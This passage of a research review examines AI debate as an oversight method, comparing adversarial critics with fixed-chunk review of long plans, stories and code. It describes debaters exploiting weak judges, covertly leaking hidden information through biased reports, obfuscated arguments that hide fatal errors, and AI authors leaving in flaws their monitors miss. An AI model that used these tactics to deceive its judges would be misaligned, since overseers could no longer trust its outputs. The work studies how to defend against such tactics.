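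- **A critic that knows more than the judge.** The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. For the gpt-oss pair the critic was slightly worse, and for the smaller Qwen pair it was 0.7 points better.
- **A judge that checks.** The judge must treat the critic's statement as a claim to verify. In correct verdicts, the judges that benefited did their own checking 91 to 100% of the time in debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67 to 82% of its consultancies but only 16 to 31% of its debates. It summarised what the critic had said and left it there.

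This pattern fits the five pairs, and Elasky and colleagues present it as a hypothesis. Both conditions look easier to meet for a long artifact. A critic that has read the whole plan knows more than a judge who has read none of it, provided the critic noticed the clash. If the critic names sections 7 and 52, the judge only has to open those sections to check.

The finding about rebuttals may not carry over so well. Elasky and colleagues' judges could see the whole problem and the whole solution, so they could notice if the critic had left something out. The judge of the plan can't know about section 31 unless somebody mentions it.

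Some evidence also comes from debates on hidden texts. Kenton and colleagues cut theirs from three rounds to one and found no significant effect, and Khan and colleagues had found the same for QuALITY. But both sides still speak in a one-round debate, and with two known answers, each can guess what the other will quote and prepare for it in its opening. The defender of a plan cannot rebut in advance all 2,016 pairs of sections that an opponent might cite.

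Michael and colleagues' human debates suggest instead that the reply matters. In eight of the 24 wrong verdicts, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, before anyone could answer the deciding argument. Eight cases are too few to settle the question, and no experiment has yet removed the reply from a search for flaws in a text too long to read, where the judge depends on it most.

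Elasky and colleagues raise the possibility that critics could find inconsistencies between distant parts of a piece of writing, but did not test it.

### Human judges and weaker AI judges

People who have too little time to read the artifact may also have too little time to judge debates about it, and a weaker AI model could judge in their place. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human judges with weaker AI models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten developments in science and technology that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Judges chose the statement they thought was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

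Human judges who heard a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, while those who heard a single advisor went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group had more room to improve because it started lower, but it also finished higher. Its final accuracy was still only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. When groups of people voted after a debate, with some votes counting more than others, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

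AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop could be due to chance. Both models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn from a debate and more right answers to lose. Larger panels of AI judges did not help significantly. In panels of copies of one model, a minority with the right answer gave in to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong answer.

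In other experiments, human and AI judges differed less clearly. Khan and colleagues' human judges were more accurate than their AI judges, but debate raised the accuracy of both by 28 points over answering without help. Three of Elasky and colleagues' five AI judges also benefited, but the gpt-oss judge mostly stopped checking once a critic had spoken. An overseer who wants to use an AI judge would therefore have to test that particular judge first.

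These studies asked models to argue, and at most selected their most persuasive attempts. None trained the models to win debates before measuring the judges. If opposition helps mainly by rewarding a thorough search, much of its effect would appear only after training. Carro and colleagues mention early results from such training in their review of related work. Wells and colleagues (2026) improved mathematical reasoning by training debaters against a weaker AI judge, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton's group more recently found that debate training led to less gaming of the reward than ordinary training on AI feedback.

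### Whether a chain of objections is also a way of splitting

The experiments do not show why opposition should work in principle. The usual justification is that a debate approximates the answer that a large tree of people would reach through factored cognition. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski tries to justify debate without relying on factored cognition.

Demski starts from Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis that if an outcome would violate someone's values, it is possible to explain to that person why. Demski calls an explanation that overturns a proposal a defeater. In the crane example, the two clashing bookings are a defeater for "the plan is sound". But an AI could also learn to invent convincing defeaters for good proposals, so Demski also assumes that every bad defeater has a defeater of its own. If the planners had hired a second crane in time, section 31 would defeat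 the objection about sections 7 and 52.

Both assumptions require only that somebody can point out what is wrong whenever an argument is bad, not that a person could divide the question into parts.

Demski then designs a scoring rule under which honest players would rather concede than bluff. The judge assesses each move as if nobody will answer it. A player who seems to defeat the previous argument gets 1 point, the player whose argument fell loses 2, and conceding earns nothing. Suppose the debate ends after any given move with probability p, and that the other side exposes a bluff whenever the debate continues. If the penalty is L points, a bluff is worth on average

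1 − L(1 − p)

With a penalty of 1 point, the expected gain from bluffing is p, the chance that the debate ends before anyone answers, so bluffing always gains a little on average. With a penalty of 2 points, the expected gain is 2p − 1, so bluffing loses points on average when p is below one half.

This version doesn't require the judge to assume that one of the debaters is honest, but it covers only questions whose answers a judge can check once they have been laid out. In computer science these are the problems in the class NP, which is thought to be much smaller than PSPACE, the class covered by Irving and colleagues' analysis. Whether two sections contradict each other is a question of this kind.

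Rohin Shah replied in the comments that Demski had not left factored cognition behind. Shah distinguishes two versions of it:

- **Strong factored cognition:** a person can either answer any question directly, or break it into smaller questions and combine the answers.
- **Weak factored cognition:** for every question with a correct answer, there is some tree of smaller questions that a person could check. The person must be able to verify each question at the bottom, and each answer higher up on the assumption that the answers below it are right.

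Iterated amplification needs strong factored cognition, because a person splits the task. Debate needs only the weak version, because the debaters find the tree of subquestions and the person checks it. In the construction plan, the strong version requires the judge to think of asking about equipment, while the weak version only requires the judge to recognise the clash when somebody points it out.

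Shah then turned Demski's defeaters into such a tree. The top question is whether the plan is sound. The first smaller question is what the best objection to the plan is, and the answer is sections 7 and 52. The next is whether that objection stands, which depends on the best reply to it, and so on. Each question is small, so a chain of objections and replies is itself a decomposition.

Demski mainly answered that the judge cannot check some of those questions. A person can verify that sections 7 and 52 clash, but not that no better objection exists. Shah agreed that the judge has to take this on trust, but argued that the trust is justified if the debaters play as well as possible. Demski also objected that some true answers have no argument to support them. If Plato had fish for lunch two days before he met Socrates, no tree of questions could establish it now. The assumption about defeaters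 is that people can expose bad arguments, not that they can support every truth.

Both also worried that a dishonest debater could keep an argument going forever by always pushing the contradiction one step further down. Shah preferred rules that force each side to respond to the other's specific claims.

Demski conceded that the case for the unusual scoring rule was weak, because if a dishonest player can always find another convincing reply, the judge cannot tell honest play from dishonest play under any scoring rule. Shah conceded that Demski's assumptions did not seem to imply weak factored cognition after all. They came close to agreeing on what debate needs. Shah thought that at least some good arguments must have no convincing reply. Demski preferred to assume only that false replies are harder to find than true ones during training, and Shah accepted that an argument for debate could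 rest on that.

A debater does two jobs in this exchange. The first is finding the tree, which a neutral assistant with enough ability could also do. The second is giving the judge some reason to trust that no one could have raised a better objection. Opposition matters for the second job, because an opponent who loses by staying silent has at least a motive to look for a better objection, while a neutral assistant's report that it found none is only as reliable as its search was thorough.

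### The missing comparison

No study appears to have tested adversarial selection against fixed chunks on the same long artifacts. The closest is *Beyond Top-K* (2026), which compares an agent that chooses what to read with a search over fixed chunks, on 51 questions about a 780-page financial report. Neither arrangement includes an opponent.

The report consists mostly of tables, and a number's unit often appears in a heading many lines above it. With fixed-size chunks, up to 67.4% of the chunks containing numbers lost their units. A splitter designed for tables cut that to 0.3%, but 27 to 30% of the chunks still lacked the heading that gives the financial year, whatever the chunk size.

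The agent that could open and read parts of the report answered 58.8% of the questions correctly, while the search over chunks answered 15.7%. To check whether the agent's repeated attempts explained the difference, the researchers gave the same agent a tool that returned only the best-matching chunks, and it answered 27.5% correctly. So most of the gain came from letting the agent choose what to read rather than from letting it try again.

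Missing evidence accounts for only part of the gap. In round numbers, the agent got 30 questions right and the search got eight, a difference of 22. The search did not find the necessary passage for 13 questions. Even if the agent got all 13 right, at least nine of the 22 came from questions where the search found the passage but the model still answered wrongly, perhaps because the chunk had lost its headings.

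These results favour adaptive selection over a split made in advance, but the search was not full fixed partitioning, since no reader went through every chunk. The questions also told both systems what to look for. Testing the claim about debate would require long artifacts with planted cross-cutting flaws, and the same reading time for the judge under each method. One group of judges would get reports from chunk readers, a second passages from a neutral assistant, a third passages from an opponent, and a fourth the opponent's passages with the defender's reply. Some of the artifacts would have to be sound, to measure how often a hostile selection of true passages leads a judge to reject good work.

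## Flaws that a few distant passages can show

A fair comparison of debate and chunks needs planted flaws. Researchers who study stories and computer code have already collected many that are suitable because two or three passages are enough to show them. These include contradictions, pieces of code that are dangerous only in combination, and required steps missing from the artifact. How much a fixed split loses on them depends mostly on how far apart the passages are and on what the chunk readers may report.

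### Contradictions in stories

A contradiction is the simplest case. Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, call it a continuity error and define it by what the rest of the story implies. Let F be the set of statements that are true in the story. A statement e in F is a continuity error if

(F without e) implies not-e

In other words, a reader who believed everything else in the story would have to conclude that e is false. For example, the Sherlock Holmes stories put Watson's old war wound in two different places, so a reader who trusts one passage must reject the other. A fuller definition also includes the reader's background knowledge. The crane clash counts as an error only under this definition, because sections 7 and 52 conflict only for a reader who knows that a crane cannot be at two sites at once. The witness is e together with the few statements that rule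 it out.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, measured how far apart such statements usually are. Their ConStory-Bench, the benchmark that Wan and Chen later adapted for longer stories, contains 2,000 prompts. AI models wrote the stories, and a checker that runs on OpenAI's o4-mini looked for contradictions in four steps:

1. For each of five groups of errors, such as timeline or characterisation, the model scans the story and extracts passages that might conflict with others.
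2. It compares the extracted passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory.
3. For each contradiction, it records both quotations, their positions and the reason they conflict.
4. It puts the results in a standard format, so that a person can look up every quotation.

The checker thus produces a witness for each flaw, though it has no stake in the verdict. Li, Guo and colleagues measured the distance between the two passages as a share of the story's length. When reviewers cut an artifact into eight equal chunks, each chunk is 12.5% of its length.

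| Kind of contradiction | Average distance (% of the story) | Distance in chunks of one eighth |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | 31.0 | 2.5 |
| Dates and seasons | 29.7 | 2.4 |
| What characters remember | 25.4 | 2.0 |
| Quantities | 23.8 | 1.9 |
| Rules of the story's world | 23.4 | 1.9 |
| Names | 23.3 | 1.9 |
| Point of view | 4.7 | 0.4 |

Two passages more than one chunk apart never go to the same reader, and for every kind of flaw except point of view the average distance is nearly two chunks or more. A slip in point of view, where the narrator switches from "he" to "I" within a scene, is much easier to catch with a fixed split. If a pair 4.7% of the text apart is placed at random, one reader sees both passages about 62% of the time (1 − 4.7/12.5), and a small overlap between neighbouring chunks would catch most of the rest.

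The averages don't show how the distances are spread, and some geographical contradictions probably lie close together. They also cover only the contradictions that o4-mini detected. If it missed distant pairs more often than close ones, the true averages are larger. In a story of 9,000 words, 31% is about 2,800 words, and nobody has shown that the proportions hold in a novel.

To test the checker, Li, Guo and colleagues had another model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors. The checker found 550 of them (55.0%), and 72 of its 622 reports matched no planted error. Two professional web novelists read the same stories. Their detection rate was 17.1% according to the text of the study, but the average in its table of results is 13.9%. They finished all 200 stories within two days, which leaves less than five minutes a story in an eight-hour day, and a story of 8,000 words takes about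 half an hour to read. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how well a careful author can spot contradictions, but their situation resembles that of an overseer with too much to read.

The hurried authors did worst on facts such as names, numbers and eye colour, where they found 6.8% of the planted errors, compared with 24.2% for characterisation. The checker found about 60% of the errors in both categories. It did worst on narrative and style (35.0%), which includes slips in point of view. Chunk readers are well placed to catch those slips, so the two methods could complement each other, but no one has tried them together on these stories.

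Sclar and colleagues gave nine students of English more manageable material, stories averaging 731 words, half of which contained an error that a model had introduced and people had verified. The students judged the stories correctly 76% of the time. Their mistakes came mainly from overlooking details, and they rarely reasoned badly about details they had noticed. This is encouraging for adversarial selection, because an opponent who quotes both of the passages that reveal an error points out details the reader might have overlooked. Fixed partitioning doesn't give this help to a reader whose chunk contains only one of the passages.

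In 2025, the best model that Sclar and colleagues tried on longer stories, averaging 2,703 words, was right only 61% of the time. The 2026 judge in Wan and Chen's test did far better, but it was tested on conspicuous contradictions.

### Functions read in isolation

Computer programs consist of functions, blocks of code that each do one job and can call other functions. Tools that look for security flaws often judge functions one at a time. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers on using machine learning to find such flaws, and in 88% of them, the task was to answer a yes-or-no question about a single function. This is fixed partitioning in which the report on each part is only a yes or no.

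Two of the researchers spent more than 150 hours examining 300 functions that popular datasets label as vulnerable, meaning that an attacker could exploit them. They concluded that only 151 were, and that a reader needed information from outside the function to tell in every one of those cases. Depending on the dataset, the missing information was another function that the code called in 43 to 52% of cases, and the input that other functions passed in for 40 to 47%.

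In one of their examples, a function divides the size of some data by the number of parts to split it into. If that number is zero, the program crashes. The function doesn't check for zero, but the code is safe if every caller does. A reader who sees only the function and must answer yes or no to whether the code is safe has to guess whether the callers check.

*Graph Is the Verifier* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower figure. Of 138 sampled vulnerable functions, 99 (71.7%) needed evidence from outside the function. In 60% of these, the evidence was inside a called function, and in 19% it was a check that a caller did or didn't make. In the rest, it was in definitions elsewhere in the program or in earlier steps of the data's path. The two studies used different standards. Risse and colleagues judged the functions themselves, while the 2026 study had Claude Opus 4.8 judge them,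 with a summary of the confirmed defect for each. Knowing what to look for may have made some functions seem easier to judge without outside evidence.

The evidence for a flaw can be more than one function call away. In *VULPO*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe a function that asks a helper for a piece of text and uses the result without checking it. The helper looks harmless, but it calls a second helper that returns nothing when memory runs out. The witness therefore consists of three functions. A small model, Qwen3-4B, consistently called the first function safe when shown it alone, but recognised the missing check when also shown the other two.

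Detectors that judge functions in isolation can still score well. Risse and colleagues trained a simple program on word counts alone, ignoring the order and structure of the code, and it scored about as well as the leading detectors. Some words in the datasets evidently correlate with the "vulnerable" label. Similarly, if overseers grade chunk readers by planting faults that share a style, the readers may learn the style and seem far better at finding faults than they are.

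Adding the missing context does not always help. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function-Level Analysis*, gave two small models the target function together with its callers, the functions it called and the global variables it used. Accuracy fell for both models on all three datasets, each split evenly between vulnerable and safe functions. UniXcoder, the better of the two, dropped from 56.7% to 54.2% on one dataset. The inputs were limited to 1,024 tokens, so the result may not hold for current large models. But even a selected and condensed version of the context did not help these two models.

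Accuracy improved when the researchers trained a larger model to write out its reasoning about the selected context. On two datasets it reached 64.9 to 73.8%, compared with 58.2 to 63.7% for UniXcoder, and on the third it reached 67.8%, compared with 56.7%. Removing the reasoning step lowered accuracy by 12.5 to 21.4 points, while removing the selection step lowered it by 1.6 to 2.4, so most of the benefit came from relating the pieces of code to one another. An opponent who says "this caller passes in zero, and this function divides by it" supplies that relation as well as the passages, whereas a search tool supplies only the passages.

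Choosing the right context is also difficult. *Graph Is the Verifier* scored systems on pairs of a vulnerable function and its repaired version, counting a pair only if both verdicts were right. Random guessing would get 25%. Claude Opus 4.7 got 27.3%, and a much smaller model that had learned to request callers and called functions got 37.8%. An earlier agent, JitVul, could follow the same calls but trailed the small model by 32.7 points. The small model's training rewarded it partly for citing the same points in the code that a stronger model cited. After that stage of training, it made 4.3 requests per function instead of 7.6 and got better results.

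Reports on single chunks are more useful when readers can state the conditions under which a chunk would fail. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, Liu and Böhme (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read one function at a time, infer what the developer had assumed, and report when each assumption would fail. One function let a user cancel a payment after checking only that the payment belonged to the same website. The method, CREED, reported that any user of the site could cancel someone else's payment. It correctly explained 39 of 50 recent vulnerabilities.

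This is compatible with what Risse and colleagues found. Someone who reads only one function still can't tell whether the program is vulnerable, but they can report that the function crashes if the number is zero, and someone who can see the callers can check that report.

The drawback is that CREED produces many reports. It made 310 findings on the 50 functions, about eight for each known flaw it explained. At that rate a codebase of 10,000 functions would yield 62,000 findings, though safe functions may produce fewer. An opponent with access to the whole codebase could check the callers for each finding and show the judge only a function and the one caller that actually passes it a zero.

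### When something is missing

Some flaws are omissions. Sclar and colleagues count unfinished storylines as a separate kind of plot hole, and ConStory-Bench's checker looks for important objects or mysteries that the story introduces and then drops. In code, the omission may be a missing input check. No passage shows such a flaw, because the evidence is that the missing element appears nowhere in the artifact.

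Suppose section 12 of the construction plan requires an inspection of the scaffolding before anyone climbs it, and the opponent claims that no section schedules one. To confirm this without help, the judge would have to read the other 63 sections, which takes 5 hours 15 minutes. The opponent's word is not enough, because the opponent could make the same claim just as easily about a plan that does schedule the inspection.

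The defender's reply solves this. If section 40 schedules the inspection, the defender cites it, and the judge has read two sections in ten minutes. If the defender cites a section that turns out to be about inspecting the drains, the judge can see that. If the defender has nothing to cite, the judge accepts that the inspection is missing after reading only section 12. The opponent can prove the crane clash by citing a few passages, but a dispute over an omission depends on what the defender can cite. A procedure that hears only the opponent, such as consultancy against the plan, therefore cannot settle it, even with a very able advisor.

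The wording of the claim also matters. In the division-by-zero example, an opponent might say that no caller checks the number. A defender can refute that by pointing to one caller that does, but the program may still crash if another caller skips the check. The opponent should instead name a caller that passes the number on unchecked. The defender can then answer with a check elsewhere on the same route, perhaps in the code that first reads the number from a file, and the opponent can reply that this check lets zero through. The judge then has one place in the code to read for each move.

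*Graph Is the Verifier* has a single model make a similar second move. The stronger model whose investigations served as training examples had to search at least once for evidence against its own claim, such as a check on the suspected route, before it could report a vulnerability. This takes less work than a debate, but a model that overlooked a check while forming its suspicion may overlook it again. One weak search also satisfies the rule, whereas a defender in a debate loses if it gives up too soon.

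Fixed partitioning handles omissions well when the reviewers know in advance what the artifact has to contain. Each of the eight readers looks for a scaffolding inspection, and if all eight find none, the aggregator concludes that it is missing. Confirming an absence requires checking every part of the artifact, which fixed partitioning does. But if each reader has a one-in-20 chance of wrongly reporting an inspection, a plan that lacks one gets at least one such report 34% of the time. The aggregator can prevent most of these errors by requiring readers to quote the inspection they report.

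Chunk reports work less well when nobody knows in advance what the artifact should contain. In a novel, the reader of chapter 2 may notice a locked box but can't know that it never appears again, and the readers of later chapters don't know about it. The aggregator could catch this if each reader's notes listed every thread that the chunk opens or closes. Reviewers could also go through the novel twice, first to collect open threads and then to look for their endings. With 200 chunks and five threads in each, every reader on the second pass would have up to 1,000 threads to watch for. An opponent needs to name only one thread as unresolved, and the defender then has to find where the story returns to it.

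### Two true passages that mislead

Sections 7 and 52 are genuine passages, and they seem to conflict until the judge reads section 31, which introduces a second crane. Such cases are common in fiction. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) gives an example in which Leo leaves a key in a drawer, and Mara moves it into a hollow book while he is away. Leo still believes it is in the drawer. A judge who reads only where the key is and where Leo looks for it may see a contradiction, because only the passage about Mara explains the difference.

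Sclar and colleagues used a model trained to recognise contradictions between two sentences to check every pair of sentences in each story. It was right about whether a story contained an error 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. On a stricter measure that also required identifying the right sentences, it scored 0.04, while a program that always answered "no error" scored 0.50. Sentences that agree in context often seem to conflict when read alone. A story of 731 words might have 40 sentences, which form 1,560 ordered pairs, so a false alarm on one pair in 100 would produce about 16 per story. Repeated splits that bring every pair of sections together would have the same problem, although sections carry more context than single sentences.

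Models that read the whole story also report false errors. Sclar and colleagues found that they mistook a bluff or feigned kindness for inconsistent behaviour, miscounted the characters still alive, and treated magic in fairy tales as an error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged a character for trying on several suits after promising not to try any suit more than once. ConStory-Bench's checker may have made a similar mistake in one of its published examples. The narrator plays music beneath the ruins of an opera house, and a later sentence describes a night when the house was full of life. The checker reported a contradiction, but the later sentence begins "It happened on a night", which sounds like a memory of an earlier time.

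Li, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark cannot separate errors from contradictions the author intended, such as a surprise ending or information held back until later. They treat every pair as either consistent or contradictory.

Reports from fixed partitioning can also create false contradictions. In one fairy tale, a dragon falls asleep for a year, his brothers wake him, and he chases the prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the brothers, so the dragon seemed to chase the prince while asleep. Sclar and colleagues ran their best detector on 200 fairy tales and on several models' summaries of them. It flagged errors in 31% of the original stories and 45% of GPT-4o's summaries, the lowest rate among the models. An aggregator who reads only summaries may therefore reject a sound novel because a chunk reader left something out.

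### What a reply can repair

A defender who may cite more of the artifact can answer many of these accusations, as with the second crane. For the key, the defender quotes the passage where Mara moves it.

Liu and Böhme's results suggest how much this could help. They checked the first finding that CREED reported for each of the 50 functions, and 37 were right. Ten of the 13 false alarms described a real danger that a caller or a called function already prevented, so a defender with the codebase could have pointed to the safeguard. If defenders had removed all ten and none of the correct findings, the share of correct findings would have risen from 74% to 92.5% (37 of 40).

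A reply from someone who cannot see the rest of the code is much less useful. Liu and Böhme also tried VulTrial, in which three agents debate and filter a fourth agent's findings. When they replaced the fourth agent with CREED, the number of findings per explained flaw fell from 7.9 to 2.8, but the number of flaws explained also fell, from 39 to 18. The agents saw only the function, so they could dispute a finding but could not check whether the danger was real. No one has yet repeated the test with the whole codebase available to the defending side.

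A defender's reply also helps only if the judge takes it seriously. Sclar and colleagues saw 2025 reasoning models settle on a suspected plot hole and stick to it even when the suspicion was wrong. Those models worked without a defender, but an AI judge that has just read two passages that seem to conflict may dismiss a third that reconciles them as an excuse, so an overseer should test the judge on sound artifacts, using pairs of passages that only appear to conflict.

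The opponent's reward also affects how often it raises false objections. In *Graph Is the Verifier*, a model rewarded only for a correct verdict called both the vulnerable function and its repaired version vulnerable in 31.7% of pairs, compared with 19.0% when the reward also covered the cited evidence and the type of flaw. An opponent in a debate has the same incentive to accuse too readily, and a penalty for refuted objections, like the one in Demski's scoring rule, would help to counter it.

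A defender cannot resolve every contradiction by quoting a passage. The defender can quote the scene that shows a character was bluffing, but no sentence in a fairy tale explains that horses can talk there. If a narrator lies and the book never exposes the lie, the defender can offer only an interpretation. The judge then needs to know the genre, and perhaps the whole book, to decide whether the author made a mistake.

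Correct verdicts can also leave a judge with a false impression. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study this theoretically in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, using a version of debate with cross-examination in which one debater reports a probability at every step. The judge accepts small inaccuracies, so the debater can bias each report slightly in one direction without risking the win. Each bias reveals very little about a separate, hidden question, but the total information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose that the cross-examiner look for discrepancies that persist across several rounds, but this requires more work from the judge and limits only this strategy.

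Language models can produce debates with a similar hidden aim. In *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (2026), researchers privately gave one debater a second question about the story and a target answer to it. The debater still defended the same answer to the question under debate. The researchers obtained such transcripts for 184 of 222 items.

An opponent who has found several real clashes in a construction plan could choose the one that makes the builder look most careless. The judge would be right to reject the plan but might wrongly conclude that the builder is incompetent. The defender could cite good work elsewhere in the plan but has no reason to, because it would not change the verdict.

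## When the opponent cannot find the flaw

Adversarial selection moves the work of searching from the judge to the opponent. In the crane debate, the judge reads only three sections because the opponent has already read all 64 and found the clash. If the opponent raises no objection, the judge approves the plan without reading any of it, and the opponent's silence is the only evidence that the plan is sound.

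Some proposals rely entirely on the opponent to find flaws. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 proposal for doubly-efficient debate, people judge debates only during training. Afterwards, users trust the first model's output unless the second model points out a flaw.

### What silence is worth

Silence is good evidence only if the opponent would probably have found a flaw. Suppose that 30% of a builder's plans contain a clash and that the opponent never objects to a sound plan. If the opponent finds 95% of clashes, it stays silent on 70% of plans because they are sound and on 1.5% because it missed the clash. A plan that draws no objection then has a 2% chance of containing a clash (1.5/71.5). A weaker opponent's silence means much less:

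| Share of clashes the opponent finds | Chance of a clash if it stays silent |
|---|---|
| 95% | 2% |
| 55% | 16% |
| 5% | 29% |

The 55% is roughly what ConStory-Bench's checker achieved on planted errors in stories.

An opponent needs only one flaw to win, so its failure to find one is stronger evidence that a plan doesn't have many flaws than that it has none. If the opponent has an independent 20% chance of spotting each clash, it finds at least one of ten clashes 89% of the time but misses a lone clash 80% of the time.

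An overseer can estimate the opponent's detection rate by planting clashes, but the estimate holds only for clashes like the planted ones. An AI author that has learned which clashes the opponent overlooks could leave those in the plan. A rate measured on short plans may also be too high for long ones, because AI judges that search a whole story for errors report fewer per page as stories get longer.

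### Errors that neither side can locate

Sometimes the opponent knows that a flaw exists but cannot show it to the judge. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes this problem in physics debates between people. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. The team kept changing the rules to stop dishonest debaters from dodging questions, using ambiguous words or implying falsehoods through true statements. Even after these changes, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. As far as the team could tell, this was possible for every physics question it was studying.

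Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. It has these features:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong.
- A few false steps are enough to invalidate the argument.
- The argument is too long for anyone to find a false step by checking at random.
- Neither debater knows where the false steps are.

An honest debater who cannot find the flaw can say only that each step has a small chance of being false. A dishonest critic can say the same about a long, correct argument. If one step in 1,000 is false, a judge who checks ten random steps finds no error about 99% of the time, compared with 100% of the time for a correct argument.

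Their simplest example is the question of whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, has any prime factors besides itself. The honest debater shows that it does with a test, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no such factor below X and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which one could also factor RSA-2048, which is extremely hard. The dishonest debater can also insist that some step of the honest proof is wrong without saying which.

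Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. The judge could then count the failure to find a mistake as evidence for the proof, while giving no weight to the failure to find a factor. In the physics debates, they saw no comparable way to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones. An expert may find an argument suspicious only because of long experience with similar problems, which is hard to pass on to a judge in a debate.

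A dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the error will end up. In Barnes and Christiano's method, the debater picks a related claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about even odds if it is wrong, then argues for the claim and argues that it implies the answer. Formal logic shows why this works. To defend a false statement F, the debater picks a statement A that neither side can settle, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". If A is true, "A implies F" is false. Otherwise, "A" is false. The debater can split each assertion again with a new statement, giving four assertions, exactly one of them false. After ten rounds, only one of 1,024 assertions is false.

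Honest arguments can be almost as unwieldy. Barnes and Christiano mapped one that had about 30 claims when they had filled in less than half of it. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side on the smallest claims, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask.

They expect iterated amplification to have the same problem. A model may split a question into smaller ones that no helper can answer reliably, and the resulting wrong answer looks right unless somebody expands the whole tree of questions. Fixed partitioning is also vulnerable when the artifact is an argument, such as a 1,000-step case that a bridge is safe. Suppose 100 readers check ten steps each and all report that they are 99% sure their steps hold. The aggregator can't tell whether they are cautious about a sound argument or whether one of them has read the fatal error without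 recognising it.

The crane clash is not obfuscated in this sense. Anyone who reads sections 7 and 52 together can see it, so more searching will find it. A closer example of obfuscation would be a 40-week schedule that an experienced builder knows is impossible, although each estimate looks reasonable and the builder can't say which one is badly wrong.

It is unclear how often AI debaters would produce such arguments. Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 debate proposal, thinks later oversight experiments have been too underpowered to detect the problem, and hopes to build datasets that test for it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) write in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that debate needs, among other things, a solution to obfuscated arguments before it can ensure that training rewards the right behaviour.

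### Writing out every step

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by requiring one model to write out the whole argument, so that the other can read every step before challenging one. The honest debater can win with work that stays in proportion to the original problem, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power.

For the construction plan, the defender would state separately for each of the 2,016 pairs of sections that the two do not clash. The opponent would check every statement and challenge the one about sections 7 and 52, which the judge could settle in ten minutes. If the opponent can judge each pair about as well as a person can, its silence is strong evidence that no two sections clash, because it only has to answer a long list of easy questions.

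The method works only for arguments that a person could have checked by reading them in full. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this burden with an AI system that writes a large change to a codebase. The system would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance, whereas an ordinary debate needs detail only on the few points in dispute.

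Human judgments are also uncertain, so the 2023 protocol can treat each answer as a probability. Suppose that shifting the probabilities of all the human answers by up to one percentage point shifts the probability of the conclusion by at most K points. The number of human answers the judge needs then grows with K². A plan that is sound only if all 2,016 pairs are free of clashes has a K of about 2,016, and K² is about four million. Asking a person about every pair would take far fewer answers. This problem does not arise for clashes that every judge would recognise, because the protocol for certain answers needs only a fixed number of human answers.

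### Making the defender find the error

Prover-estimator debate puts the burden of finding an error on the defender. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues call the defender Alice and the opponent Bob:

1. Alice splits her claim into a few smaller claims that together support it.
2. Bob gives the probability that each smaller claim is true, without having to say which one is false.
3. Alice picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
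4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice gains points if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses points if she is wrong. Larger errors are worth more points. Before the last round, the protocol measures the error by comparing Bob's probability for a claim with what his probabilities for its parts imply. In the last round, it compares his probability with a person's verdict.

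Suppose Alice has split a false claim into ten parts. One part is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks a part at random and says that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten the part is true and she gains 0.1, and one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. On average she gains nothing:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Here Bob doesn't need to find the false part to win, as he would in an ordinary debate, because Alice can't show that his doubts are misplaced. An AI system that wrote a large change to a codebase would therefore need to supply enough tests to show that the code as a whole is probably correct, even if Bob doubted each individual test.

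Bob can also use vague doubt against a true claim. If all ten parts are true, he can insist that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the claim but off by only 0.1 on each part. With 2,016 parts, he would be off by 1/2,016 on each. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit their guarantee that an honest Alice comes out ahead to stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. They also multiply the points at stake by ρ each round, so that catching Bob late makes up for what Alice lost earlier.

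Their guarantee against a dishonest Alice doesn't need stability. When an argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it whether or not it is true. They see this as erring on the side of safety, and suggest that debaters could back precise claims, such as mathematical ones, with proofs that a computer can check. A program could likewise check the booking clash, leaving the debate for questions such as whether the concrete has enough time to set.

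The guarantees hold on average over many questions, so the payoff on a single question can be misleading. The bound on Bob's computation grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split, and for ten parts that factor is about a billion. The definition of stability in an early preprint caused an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

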